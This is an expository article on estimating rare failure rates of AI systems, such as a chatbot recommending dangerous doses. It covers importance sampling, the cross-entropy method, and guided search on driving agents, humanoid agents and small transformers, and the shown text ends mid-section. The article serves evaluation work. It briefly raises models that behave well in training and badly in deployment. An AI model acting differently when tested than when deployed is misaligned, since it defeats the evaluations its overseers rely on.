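# Finding and Measuring Rare Failures of AI Systems: Importance Sampling and Search from Both Ends

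## What a rare failure is and why plain sampling misses it

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics for outcomes too infrequent to appear in an ordinary number of trials. Engineers use it to estimate the accident rate of commercial aircraft and the rate of faults in high-volume manufacturing. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe its application to language models as still in its infancy. They explain that a freshly trained model often produces undesirable text, and that further training and guardrails then make this text improbable without necessarily removing it. Testers are unlikely to see the remaining failures, but users probably will, because there are far more of them.

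Suppose a general-purpose chatbot answers health questions and, very occasionally, recommends a dose of a medicine large enough to injure the patient. The chatbot is the *target model*, the system under evaluation. The *reference distribution* is the stated distribution of inputs over which the failure probability is defined. In this example, it consists of the health questions users send, weighted by how often they send each one. The *failure event* is the set of question-and-answer pairs in which the answer gives a dangerous dose. The *judge* determines whether a given pair belongs to that set, and may be a pharmacist but is more often a classifier or another language model.

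In engineering, a failure can often be defined by measurements. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers software-driven machines such as cars and aircraft, gives the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A simulator can check that exactly. Dangerous advice in prose can't be measured this way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model fine-tuned to judge harm, which gives each output one of five scores between 0 and 1, and counts scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. The resulting estimate is the probability that the judge scores an output as harmful, so the judge's mistakes affect it.

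The reference distribution is also a choice, and the failure probability depends on it as much as on the model. If a pharmacy chain puts the same chatbot into its own app, users will ask a different mix of questions, and the failure probability will change. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports experiments on eight artificial distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters and sequences of unrelated English words. The probability of every input is easy to compute under these distributions, but the failure rates measured on them are not estimates of the rate among real users. For a model that might behave well in training and badly elsewhere, ARC suggests a deliberately wide distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to every input that could occur in deployment.

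### Two sources of chance

Chance enters twice. One source is the question that happens to arrive. The other is the answer, because a language model writes by drawing one token (a word or fragment of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a safe answer on Monday and a dangerous one on Tuesday. The *query risk* of an input x, written Q(x), is the probability that the target model's sampled output to that one fixed input is a failure. If D(x) is the probability of x under the reference distribution, the overall failure probability p is the average of the query risk:

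p = Σ D(x) · Q(x), with the sum running over all inputs x.

Very different situations can produce the same average failure rate. A rate of one in a million could mean that one question in a million, perhaps one with an unusual abbreviation for micrograms, gets a dangerous answer every time. It could also mean that every question has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer, or that one question in a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

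The best way to divide trials between new questions and repeated answers depends on how the risk is distributed. If one question in a million carries all the risk, a test set of 1,000 questions with 1,000 answers each has a 99.9% chance of missing that question, in which case no amount of repetition will reveal the failure. A million separately drawn questions with one answer each would include it about 63% of the time. If the risk is spread evenly over all questions, the two approaches work equally well.

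Researchers usually fix one of the two sources of variation. ARC runs its models at temperature 0, where the model always picks its highest-scoring token. The input then determines the output, so each query risk is either 0 or 1, and p is the share of inputs that fail. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead fix the input and study only the variation in the model's output. Angell and colleagues also begin with one input at a time because, they argue, evaluations that sample a single answer per question can give false reassurance.

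### The arithmetic of plain sampling

*Plain sampling*, or direct Monte Carlo, is the obvious way to measure p. The evaluator draws n questions independently from the reference distribution, samples one answer to each, has the judge mark every pair, and divides the number of failures by n. This estimate equals p on average, but its spread is a problem when failures are rare.

Each trial gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has variance p(1 − p). The mean of n independent trials has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error is the square root of that. Dividing the standard error by p gives the *relative error*:

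relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, the numerator is close to 1, so the relative standard error is about 1/√(np). Precision therefore depends on np, the expected number of failures in the sample, and nearly all the sampled answers are fine.

If p is one in a million, a relative error of 10% requires np to be about 100, or about 100 million samples. A pharmacist who checked one answer every ten seconds, day and night, would need almost 32 years to judge them all. A rougher estimate needs fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) suggests around a million for an event with probability one in 100,000. That yields ten failures on average and a relative error of about 32%, which is enough to estimate little more than the order of magnitude.

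With a smaller budget of 10,000 samples and a true failure rate of one in a million, plain sampling finds no failures 99% of the time and returns a *zero estimate*. In nearly all of the remaining 1% of tests, it finds one failure and estimates a rate of one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. A test of this size cannot produce an estimate close to the true rate. Even with a million samples, where one failure is expected on average, about 37% of tests find none.

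ARC designed its experiments to include this difficulty, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion and a budget of roughly 65,000 model runs. By the formula above, plain sampling would find at least one failure about half the time when the probability is one in 100,000, but in only about one experiment out of 15,000 when it is one in a billion. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) work in the same range and treat plain sampling as infeasible there.

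A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure probability. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. Ten thousand clean answers therefore rule out rates above about three in 10,000 at 95% confidence, but that bound is still 300 times the rate in the example.

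To bring the bound down to one in a million, the evaluator needs three million answers without a failure, and even a good model may well fail during the test. A chatbot whose true rate is half the limit, one in two million, would fail at least once in such a test about 78% of the time. The rule also assumes independent draws from the reference distribution, so three million prompts written by a test team would not establish this bound on the failure rate in real traffic.

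### What one in a million amounts to

The more messages a system handles, the more failures a small failure probability produces. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, about 29,000 a second. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report that draws on CNBC, gives a company figure of more than 3 billion a day from around the same time.

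Those counts are probably too low now. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of more than 1 billion active users, up from about 700 million a week in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives no new daily total, but it shows that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

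At the 2025 total of 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure that occurs on average once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. Liu and colleagues make the same calculation. In the example of the dangerous dose, only health questions count, and OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts these at more than 5% of all messages. That share of the 2025 total is at least 125 million messages a day. If one in a million of them received a dangerous answer, there would be at least 125 dangerous answers a day.

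These are averages, which differ from the chance of at least one failure. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and equate the chance of a harmful output on a given day with the expected number, which is 1. But if the queries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

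An evaluator who finds one question that the model answers with a dangerous dose knows that the failure is possible and how to trigger it, but not how often it happens. Patients might type that question every hour, or it might be a string of odd characters that no patient would ever type. Yang and colleagues point out that red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to expose its failures, can find an input that elicits a failure without establishing how frequent the failure is.

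Corso and colleagues define *falsification* as the search for any case that violates the safety requirement, and *failure probability estimation* as the computation of p. A third task, the search for the most likely failure under the reference distribution, falls between the two.

Finding a concrete failure helps developers repair a system because it shows them what went wrong and gives them training data. ARC notes that training on such failures amounts to adversarial training, in which a model learns from the inputs it failed on. Estimating the probability of failure helps developers decide whether to release the system. Corso and colleagues tie estimation to acceptance and certification, and Yang and colleagues argue that developers need a number to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and where to focus human oversight. Parulekar and Liu write that an underestimate can miss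 a real failure mode, while an overestimate raises false alarms and sends auditors to the wrong place.

Finding failures and estimating their probability are overlapping tasks. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimation is the more complete of the two, since a method that maps where failures lie will also find individual failures, including the most likely one. That holds for estimators that work by locating failures, but some of ARC's methods extrapolate from a model's internal activity and may produce a probability without finding any failures.

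### The failure distribution and the two ends of the search

The object that connects finding with estimating is the *failure distribution*: the reference distribution restricted to failures and rescaled to sum to one. When both question and answer vary, it gives each failing pair (x, y) the probability

D(x) · M(y | x) / p,

where M(y | x) is the probability that the target model answers x with y. Pairs that are not failures get zero. Adding up over the answers gives the share of all failures that a particular question causes, D(x) · Q(x) / p. A question can cause a large share because people ask it often or because its query risk is high.

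Suppose that four in five of a chatbot's dangerous answers come from confusing micrograms with milligrams, and the rest from reading a child's weight in pounds as kilograms. If a search finds only the weight error, fixing it removes only a fifth of the risk. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure in this way. Samples from the failure distribution would show both faults in their true proportions.

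Samples from the failure distribution are hard to get because its formula divides by p, the unknown failure probability that the evaluator set out to measure. Each failure that plain sampling produces is a fair draw from this distribution, but getting one takes 1/p trials on average.

Two kinds of search can find rare failures with less computation than plain sampling. *Input-side search* starts from plausible inputs and moves towards failure. For example, the evaluator varies ordinary dosage questions and keeps the changes that bring the chatbot's answers closer to a dangerous dose. *Failure-side search* starts from a given failure and looks for inputs that produce it. Here the evaluator writes down the dangerous answer and looks for questions that would lead the chatbot to give it. Using both can be called "two-ended search", though this is not an established name.

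Input-side search starts from likely questions, where D(x) is high, but may never find a failure. Failure-side search starts from a failure but may lead to questions that nobody would ask, where D(x) is practically zero. Both methods sample where failures are unusually common, so the fraction of failures among their samples is far above p. To estimate p from these samples, the evaluator has to weight each one to correct for the bias of the search.

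## How importance sampling makes rare failures common and corrects for it

Suppose, as before, that one health question in a million gets a dangerous answer every time. An evaluator who raises the frequency of that question to one in a thousand will meet it about ten times in 10,000 draws. The question now turns up 1,000 times as often as it does in real use, so the evaluator counts each dangerous answer as a thousandth of a failure. Ten of them add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 draws gives one in a million, the true rate. Statisticians call this technique *importance sampling*.

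### The estimator

The altered distribution is the *proposal distribution*, written G(x). The failure probability p is the average query risk, Σ D(x) · Q(x), and multiplying and dividing each term by G(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ G(x) · [D(x) / G(x)] · Q(x)

The sum is now an average over questions drawn from G. The ratio w(x) = D(x)/G(x) is the *importance weight*. The evaluator draws n questions from G, samples one answer to each, sets Fᵢ to 1 if the judge marks answer i as a failure and to 0 otherwise, and computes

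p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · Fᵢ

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to p over many repetitions of the whole test. Question x comes up with probability G(x) and then contributes w(x) · Q(x) on average, so G(x) cancels and the sum over all questions is p. The estimate from a single test can still be far from p.

The cancellation fails where G(x) is zero. The minimal condition given in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) is that G(x) may be zero only if x is impossible under the original distribution or is not a failure. An evaluator can therefore drop safe questions, but dropping failing questions lowers the estimate by their share of p. The evaluator must also be able to compute D(x)/G(x) for every failure found. This is easy for artificial distributions such as ARC's, but nobody has a formula for the probability that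 a user will type a particular question.

The best proposal is the failure distribution. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, this is G(x) = D(x) · Q(x)/p. Every draw is a failure and every weight equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. The evaluator can't sample from it directly without knowing p, but *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn) uses it as a target for choosing other proposals. A good proposal produces failures in roughly their real proportions, so their weights are nearly equal.

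### A worked example

Suppose the input is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and any value above 4 is a failure. The failure probability is about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 31,600. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

Now take as the proposal the same bell curve centred on 4. Half of its draws are failures. The weight is the ratio of the two curves:

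w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8−4x)

A draw of 4 has a weight of about 0.00034, and a draw of 5 about 0.000006. A draw of 3 is not a failure, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

The spread of the estimate depends on the average of w² over the failures that the proposal produces. One of the two factors of w turns the proposal back into the original distribution, so this equals the average of w over the original distribution, again counting only failures. Completing the square gives e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal number exceeds 8, which is about 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by p² gives 5.51, and so

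relative error = √((5.51 − 1)/n)

For 10%, n is about 450. The proposal does the work of plain sampling with a 7,000th of the draws.

The width of the proposal matters as well as its centre. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. For example, a bell curve centred on 4 with half the original standard deviation gives infinite variance. The estimate is still unbiased, because the curve gives every number a positive probability density, but its tails are so thin that the squared weights of large values have no finite average.

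If the evaluator knows D(x) only up to a constant factor, the usual remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This works badly with the proposal centred on 4, because values around 0 carry nearly all of the original probability but are hardly ever drawn. The sum of the weights is then usually much too small, and with 450 draws the estimate would typically be several times too high.

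### Missed failure regions

Now suppose that values below −4 are failures too, which doubles the true probability to 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. The proposal centred on 4 still gives every failure a positive probability, so the estimate is still unbiased. But the chance that one draw lands below −4 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so an evaluator with 450 draws almost certainly won't see one. The evaluator will report about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with a standard error of 10%. The true value is about ten standard errors above that estimate.

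The estimate is correct on average only because of extremely rare draws below −4, each with a weight of at least 26 billion. One such draw among 450 would push the estimated "probability" above 50 million. Bringing the true relative error down to 10% would take about 10¹⁷ draws, compared with 1.6 million for plain sampling.

The same thing can happen with the chatbot that confuses micrograms with milligrams and also misreads children's weights. If the proposal consisted almost entirely of questions about children's weights, the estimate would be stable but only about a fifth of the true rate.

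Evaluators often check their weights with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would carry about as much information. For the failures in a test it is

(Σ wᵢFᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢFᵢ)²

In the one-sided example, 450 draws contain about 225 failures and have an effective sample size of about 82. The effective sample size is also about 82 in the two-sided example, because the formula uses only the draws that occurred. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the proposal is from the distribution it should approximate. That divergence is enormous in the two-sided example, but an evaluator who estimates it from the same 450 draws won't detect this.

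The estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) that for any tolerance, there is a single sample size at which the estimated variance is very likely to be below that tolerance, whatever the problem. Some problems need far more draws than that, so a small estimated variance can't show that an estimate has converged. The sample size in their proof is enormous, but they also give a practical example with 100 coin tosses. In runs of up to a million draws, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and was misleading about the actual error.

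They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total weight instead, and continuing to sample until this share is below, say, 1% on average. They also construct a case in which this check fails. The sampler picks uniformly from N numbers, but the distribution of interest puts just over half of its probability on one of them. Until the sampler draws that number, all the weights are equal and the sample looks ideal.

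### How many draws a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis also derived a rule for the required sample size. It uses the ratio of each failure's probability under the failure distribution to its probability under the proposal. The average logarithm of this ratio over the failure distribution is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, L, and the number of draws must be roughly e^L. For plain sampling, the ratio is 1/p at every failure, so the rule gives 1/p draws, or 31,600 in the one-sided example. For the proposal centred on 4, it gives about four. An estimate begins to be usable at these sizes, and getting the relative error down to 10% takes about 100 times as many draws.

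The rule works when the logarithm of the ratio is similar for most failures. In the two-sided example, it differs greatly between the two sides, because the proposal often produces failures above 4 but almost never produces failures below −4. The rule gives about 47 million draws, far too few. The theorem allows a margin for such variation, but here the margin is almost as large as L.

Beh and colleagues replace the rule with an exact condition. As the problem gets harder, the estimate converges to the truth if and only if n becomes large compared with the ratio at practically every failure, not just on average. Below −4 the ratio is at least 4 × 10¹⁴, so the evaluator needs many times that number of draws. They also show that the estimate converges only if the proposal produces a growing number of failures. This isn't sufficient, as the two-sided example shows, because half of the draws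 there are failures.

### Fitting a proposal with the cross-entropy method

In the example, the evaluator knew where to centre the proposal. The *cross-entropy method* finds a good centre automatically. The evaluator chooses a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre, and looks for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the failure distribution. For a bell curve of fixed width, the best centre is the average of the failing draws, each weighted by its importance weight.

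The first batch of draws contains no failures to average. Kroese and colleagues solve this problem with a *score function*, a graded measure of how close a case is to failure, and a series of *levels*, intermediate thresholds on that score. In each round, they draw from the current proposal, set the level so that a fixed share of the draws (usually 1% to 10%) exceeds it, and fit the next proposal to the draws above that level.

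With a share of 10% and no sampling noise, the one-sided example takes three rounds:

1. The draws come from the original curve, centred on 0. The top tenth lies above 1.28, and the weighted average of these draws is 1.76.
2. The draws come from a curve centred on 1.76. The top tenth lies above 3.04, and the weighted average is 3.32.
3. The draws come from a curve centred on 3.32. More than a tenth of them exceed 4, so the level stops at 4, and the weighted average is 4.23.

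A final sample from the curve centred on 4.23 needs about 450 draws to reach a relative error of 10%, the same number as a sample from the proposal centred on 4.

Kroese and colleagues demonstrate the method on a project with ten activities, each of which takes a random time with an average of 1. The project is late if its longest chain of activities takes 20 or more. They fitted the proposal in five rounds of 100,000 draws, then used a million more draws to estimate the probability of lateness at 1.72 × 10⁻⁶, with an estimated relative error of 2%. A typical plain sample of a million gave 3 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 60%. The fitted proposal also shows how the project runs late. Fitting raised the average time of activity 9 from 1 to 4.0, but raised that of activity 8, which lies on only one short chain, to just 1.2.

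How well the method works depends heavily on the chosen family. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) warns that the method may fail when the failure distribution has several separate peaks or many dimensions. The two-sided example shows why separate peaks are a problem. If the score is the distance from 0, the failures on both sides average out to 0, so the best bell curve of fixed width is the original one and the evaluator is back to plain sampling. Letting the width vary as well helps, because the best curve then has a standard deviation of 4.2 and covers both sides. It needs about 1,750 draws for a relative error of 10%.

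Importance sampling is harder in many dimensions because the weights multiply. If an input has 100 independent parts, and changing the distribution of each part raises its average squared weight by 5%, the average squared weight of the whole input rises by a factor of about 130. A few draws then dominate the estimate. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, earlier importance sampling methods do not scale to systems that make long sequences of decisions. To address this, the paper uses a proposal distribution that depends on the system's current state.

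Kroese and colleagues measured the cross-entropy method's error on a problem with 80 yes-or-no variables, each of which is "yes" with probability 0.1. Failure means that at least 48 of them are "yes", which has probability 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. The method typically estimated 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with a relative error of 30%. That estimate is less than half the true value and more than five of its own standard errors below it. When they fitted the same family of distributions to samples drawn approximately from the failure distribution, the estimate was 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸.

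### Mixing in the original distribution

A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the samples from the original distribution. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that this bounds the weights. If a share a of the draws comes from D and the rest from G, the weight becomes

w(x) = D(x) / [a · D(x) + (1 − a) · G(x)]

and can never exceed 1/a. With a share of 10%, no weight is above 10.

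In the two-sided example, a defensive mixture reduces the number of draws needed for 10% relative error from about 10¹⁷ to about 8 million. That is still five times what plain sampling needs, because only a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution and the rest almost never land below −4. With 450 draws in total, about 45 come from the original distribution, and the chance that any of them falls below −4 is about 0.14%, so a small test is still very unlikely to find the missed region.

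A second proposal in the right place solves the problem. If half of the draws come from a curve centred on 4 and half from one centred on −4, about 450 draws in total are enough for both regions. But the evaluator has to know that the second region exists. For language models, Angell and colleagues use both the cross-entropy method and mixing the proposal with the original distribution.

### Stratified sampling and control variates

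*Stratified sampling* divides the inputs into groups, estimates the failure rate in each, and averages the rates, weighted by the groups' sizes. The evaluator must know what share of the reference distribution each group makes up and be able to draw from each group separately. Suppose questions about doses make up 2% of a chatbot's traffic and cause all of its failures, at an overall rate of one in a million. The failure rate among these questions is then one in 20,000. An evaluator who draws only from this group needs about 2 million draws, instead of 100 million, to estimate the overall rate with a relative error of 10%, but will miss any failures outside the group.

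*Methods of Monte Carlo Simulation*, a set of lecture notes, describes two ways to divide the draws among groups. Proportional allocation gives each group draws in proportion to its probability under the reference distribution. Optimal allocation gives more draws to groups where the outcome varies more, which requires at least a rough idea of the failure rates in advance.

A *control variate* is a second quantity that is correlated with the outcome and whose exact average the evaluator already knows. If its average in the sample differs from the exact one, the evaluator adjusts the failure estimate to compensate. This removes a fraction of the estimate's variance equal to the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of it.

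Such correlations are hard to get for rare failures under plain sampling. Suppose exactly 1% of questions mention micrograms, the model fails on one question in a million, and all of its failures are on questions that mention micrograms. The correlation between mentioning micrograms and failing is only about 0.01, so the adjustment removes about a hundredth of a percent of the variance.

Control variates are more useful with importance sampling, where some averages are known by construction. For example, when samples are drawn from a mixture of proposals, the ratio of any one proposal's density to the mixture's density averages exactly 1. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, describe how control variates built from the proposals limit how much worse the mixture can be than its best proposal, even if the evaluator doesn't know which one that is.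 This guarantee covers only the proposals in the mixture, so if they all miss a failure region, the mixture misses it too.

### A test of self-driving software

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method to estimate how often self-driving software gets into dangerous situations on a simulated highway. They modelled about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with the vehicle under test and five others. Neural networks trained on traffic data to imitate human drivers steered the other five. The reference distribution covered the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, as well as 404 numbers that determined how the simulated humans drove. The score function was the shortest time to collision during a run, and a run was a failure if this time was at or below a threshold.

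For software that relied mainly on lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, the researchers fitted the proposal in 100 rounds of 5,000 runs and then drew 100,000 runs from it. They compared the result with those from plain samples of 100,000 and 1.3 million runs. The table gives the estimated failures per 100,000 runs, with standard errors.

| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
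|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 1.98 ± 0.89 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 3.2 |
| 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 108 ± 10 | 132 ± 12 |
| 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 164 ± 14 | 185 ± 14 |

At the strictest threshold, importance sampling reduced the standard error from 1.4 to 0.89. But the 100,000 runs don't include the 500,000 used to fit the proposal. If the rate from the largest sample is right, plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 0.45, so it would have been more precise for this one estimate.

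The method did better on camera-based software, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. In that test, O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20,000 runs for fitting and 50,000 for the estimate. At the strictest threshold, they estimated 5.9 ± 1.8 failures per 100,000 runs, compared with 11.3 ± 4.6 from 50,000 plain runs. Using all 70,000 runs for plain sampling would have reduced its standard error only to about 3.9. Across their experiments, the fitted proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

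The cross-entropy estimates may be too low. For the camera-based software, the cross-entropy estimate was below the plain one at all four thresholds, and less than half of it at one. For the lidar-based software, it was below the 1.3-million-run estimate at three of the four thresholds, by about 2.5 standard errors at the 0.19 threshold. Missing a failure region would lower the estimates, but chance could also explain the pattern, especially since the thresholds share the same runs. There was no larger plain sample for the camera-based software that could settle the question.

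Under the fitted proposal, other cars boxed in the vehicle under test, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. Many of the dangerous runs were sideswipes, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues scored runs by the time to collision measured from the vehicle's centre. The centre is closer to the sides than to the front or rear, so sideswipes got the lowest scores.

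## Searching from the input side

An input-side search needs something to guide it from plausible inputs to failures, because a pass-or-fail test gives no direction until the first failure turns up. To guide the search, researchers have used weaker versions of the target, the target's gradients, and failures from earlier rounds of testing.

### Weaker versions of the same agent

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested two agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. One agent drove a car in the simulator TORCS and failed if it hit a wall. Each input was a random track shape, given by 12 numbers for the positions and curves of the track. The other agent controlled a simulated human body with 21 degrees of freedom and had to keep it standing. Each run started from one of about 60 million poses, and the agent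 failed if the body's head dropped below 70 centimetres.

Uesato and colleagues wanted to predict the query risk of each start, Q(x), which here is the probability that the agent fails on track x or from pose x. The final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples. The typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, after training on fewer than 300,000. But the agents had failed much more often earlier in training, and the training logs contained the start and outcome of every run. Without running the agent again, the researchers trained a neural network on these logs to predict failure from a run's start, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

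Each round of the search drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, computed the predicted risk of each, and ran the agent only on the riskiest one. The rounds continued until the agent failed. In the table, the search figures are medians over five agents, and the last row gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true failure rate.

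| | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Time to find one failure | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes | 77 hours | 6 minutes |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. With that time included, the guided search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. A simpler method, replaying the starts that had caused failures in training, typically needed about 10,000 runs to make the humanoid fall. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the replayed starts caused a fall.

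The fastest way to find a failure is to run the agent repeatedly from the single riskiest start, but this doesn't estimate the failure rate. To estimate it, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew random starts, kept each one with a probability based on its predicted risk f(x), and ran the agent only from those they kept. In theory, the best probability is √f(x).

The square root is there because the outcome is partly random. If each start always had the same outcome, the best proposal would be the failure distribution, which is proportional to D(x) · Q(x). When the same start can either fail or succeed, the spread of the estimate depends on the sum of D(x)² · Q(x)/G(x), which is smallest when G(x) is proportional to D(x) · √Q(x). Suppose one pose always leads to a fall, and another, equally common pose leads to one once in 100 runs. The evaluator should try the second pose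 a tenth as often as the first, rather than a hundredth, because its results vary from run to run.

The weights are also easy to compute. If the evaluator keeps a start x with probability √f(x), its weight is Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over the reference distribution. The evaluator can estimate Z by applying the predictor to many random starts, without running the agent or having a formula for D(x).

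Guidance made finding a failure about 200 times more efficient for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid, but it made estimation only about 14 and 34 times more efficient. A search can stop at the first failure it finds, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

The guided estimates, which took less compute, also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 runs of plain sampling, 36 of them had not failed once, so plain sampling gave no basis for ranking those 36. The guided estimates led to a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one plain sampling would choose on average. Later versions were not always more reliable, so taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

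### When the final agent fails differently

The method assumes that the final agent fails from roughly the same starts as its weaker versions. Their failure rates can differ. If the final agent is a thousand times less likely to fail from every start, the predictions may all be a thousand times too high, but their order is still right and the common factor cancels out of the weights.

The method fails if the final agent has a weakness that earlier versions lacked. Suppose training prevents most falls but leaves the agent unable to recover from one twisted pose that earlier versions handled well. The predictor gives that pose a low risk, so the evaluator rarely tries it, and most estimates come out too low, as they did with the missed region in the bell-curve example. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating a risk can have this effect.

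They point to several things that reduce the danger. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk, and their humanoid predictor assigns higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data. The evaluator can also replace the square root with a smaller power, which makes the selection less dependent on the predictor. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside the guided method and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation, but it can't reveal a weakness that the guided method misses if that weakness is also too rare for plain sampling to find.

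In these experiments, Uesato and colleagues checked the guided estimates against 5 million plain runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. The estimates agreed well enough to show that weak and final agents failed in similar ways in both settings. An evaluator who can't do that many plain runs has to assume this similarity.

### Gradients towards a rare token

An evaluator with full access to a language model can use its gradients, which show approximately how small changes in the input would change the output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) details the ARC experiments mentioned earlier. The experiments used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer computes a score called a *logit* for every possible next token, and in these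 experiments it always outputs the token with the highest logit.

The failure event was that the model's output was one particular token. The tokens were harmless and merely stood in for rare failures. Wu and Hilton drew inputs from eight distributions:

| Name | Random inputs | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| hex | Hexadecimal characters | 33 |
| camel | Capitalised word pieces from Python code | 33 |
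| colon | Pieces of Python code, ending with a colon | 34 |
| if | Pieces of Python code, starting with "if" | 34 |
| caps | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation | 21 |
| english | English words and punctuation | 26 |
| spanish | Words and word pieces from Spanish text | 25 |
| icl | A list such as "A for American R for Return", ending with a random letter | 29 |

For each distribution and model, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to obtain reference probabilities. They then picked 256 tokens whose probabilities fell in the range given earlier, or all such tokens if there were fewer. Each estimation method was allowed roughly 65,000 model runs.

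Their first method, *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS), changes the probabilities of the tokens at each position separately. If Dᵢ is the original distribution at position i, the proposal is

Gᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ Dᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T)

Here sᵢ(xᵢ) is the average gradient, an estimate of how much putting token xᵢ at position i raises the target token's logit. The temperature T controls how strongly the proposal favours tokens with high scores. For example, suppose a token has a 1% chance of appearing at some position and a score of 2, while all other tokens score 0. With T = 1, the proposal multiplies its relative probability by e², about 7.4, so it appears about 7% of the time.

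The scores depend on the proposal, because Wu and Hilton average the gradients over inputs drawn from it. They therefore start with all scores at zero and build them up in rounds. In each of 256 rounds, they:

1. draw 256 inputs from the current proposal,
2. compute an importance sampling estimate from them,
3. use their gradients to update the scores.

The final result is the average of the 256 estimates. The importance weights are easy to compute because both the original distribution and the proposal are products over the positions.

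ITGIS can't represent interactions between tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that favours the target token only when the last two input tokens are identical. ITGIS can at best make particular tokens more common at both positions, which misses most of the matching pairs.

*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) avoids this limitation by scoring the whole input at once:

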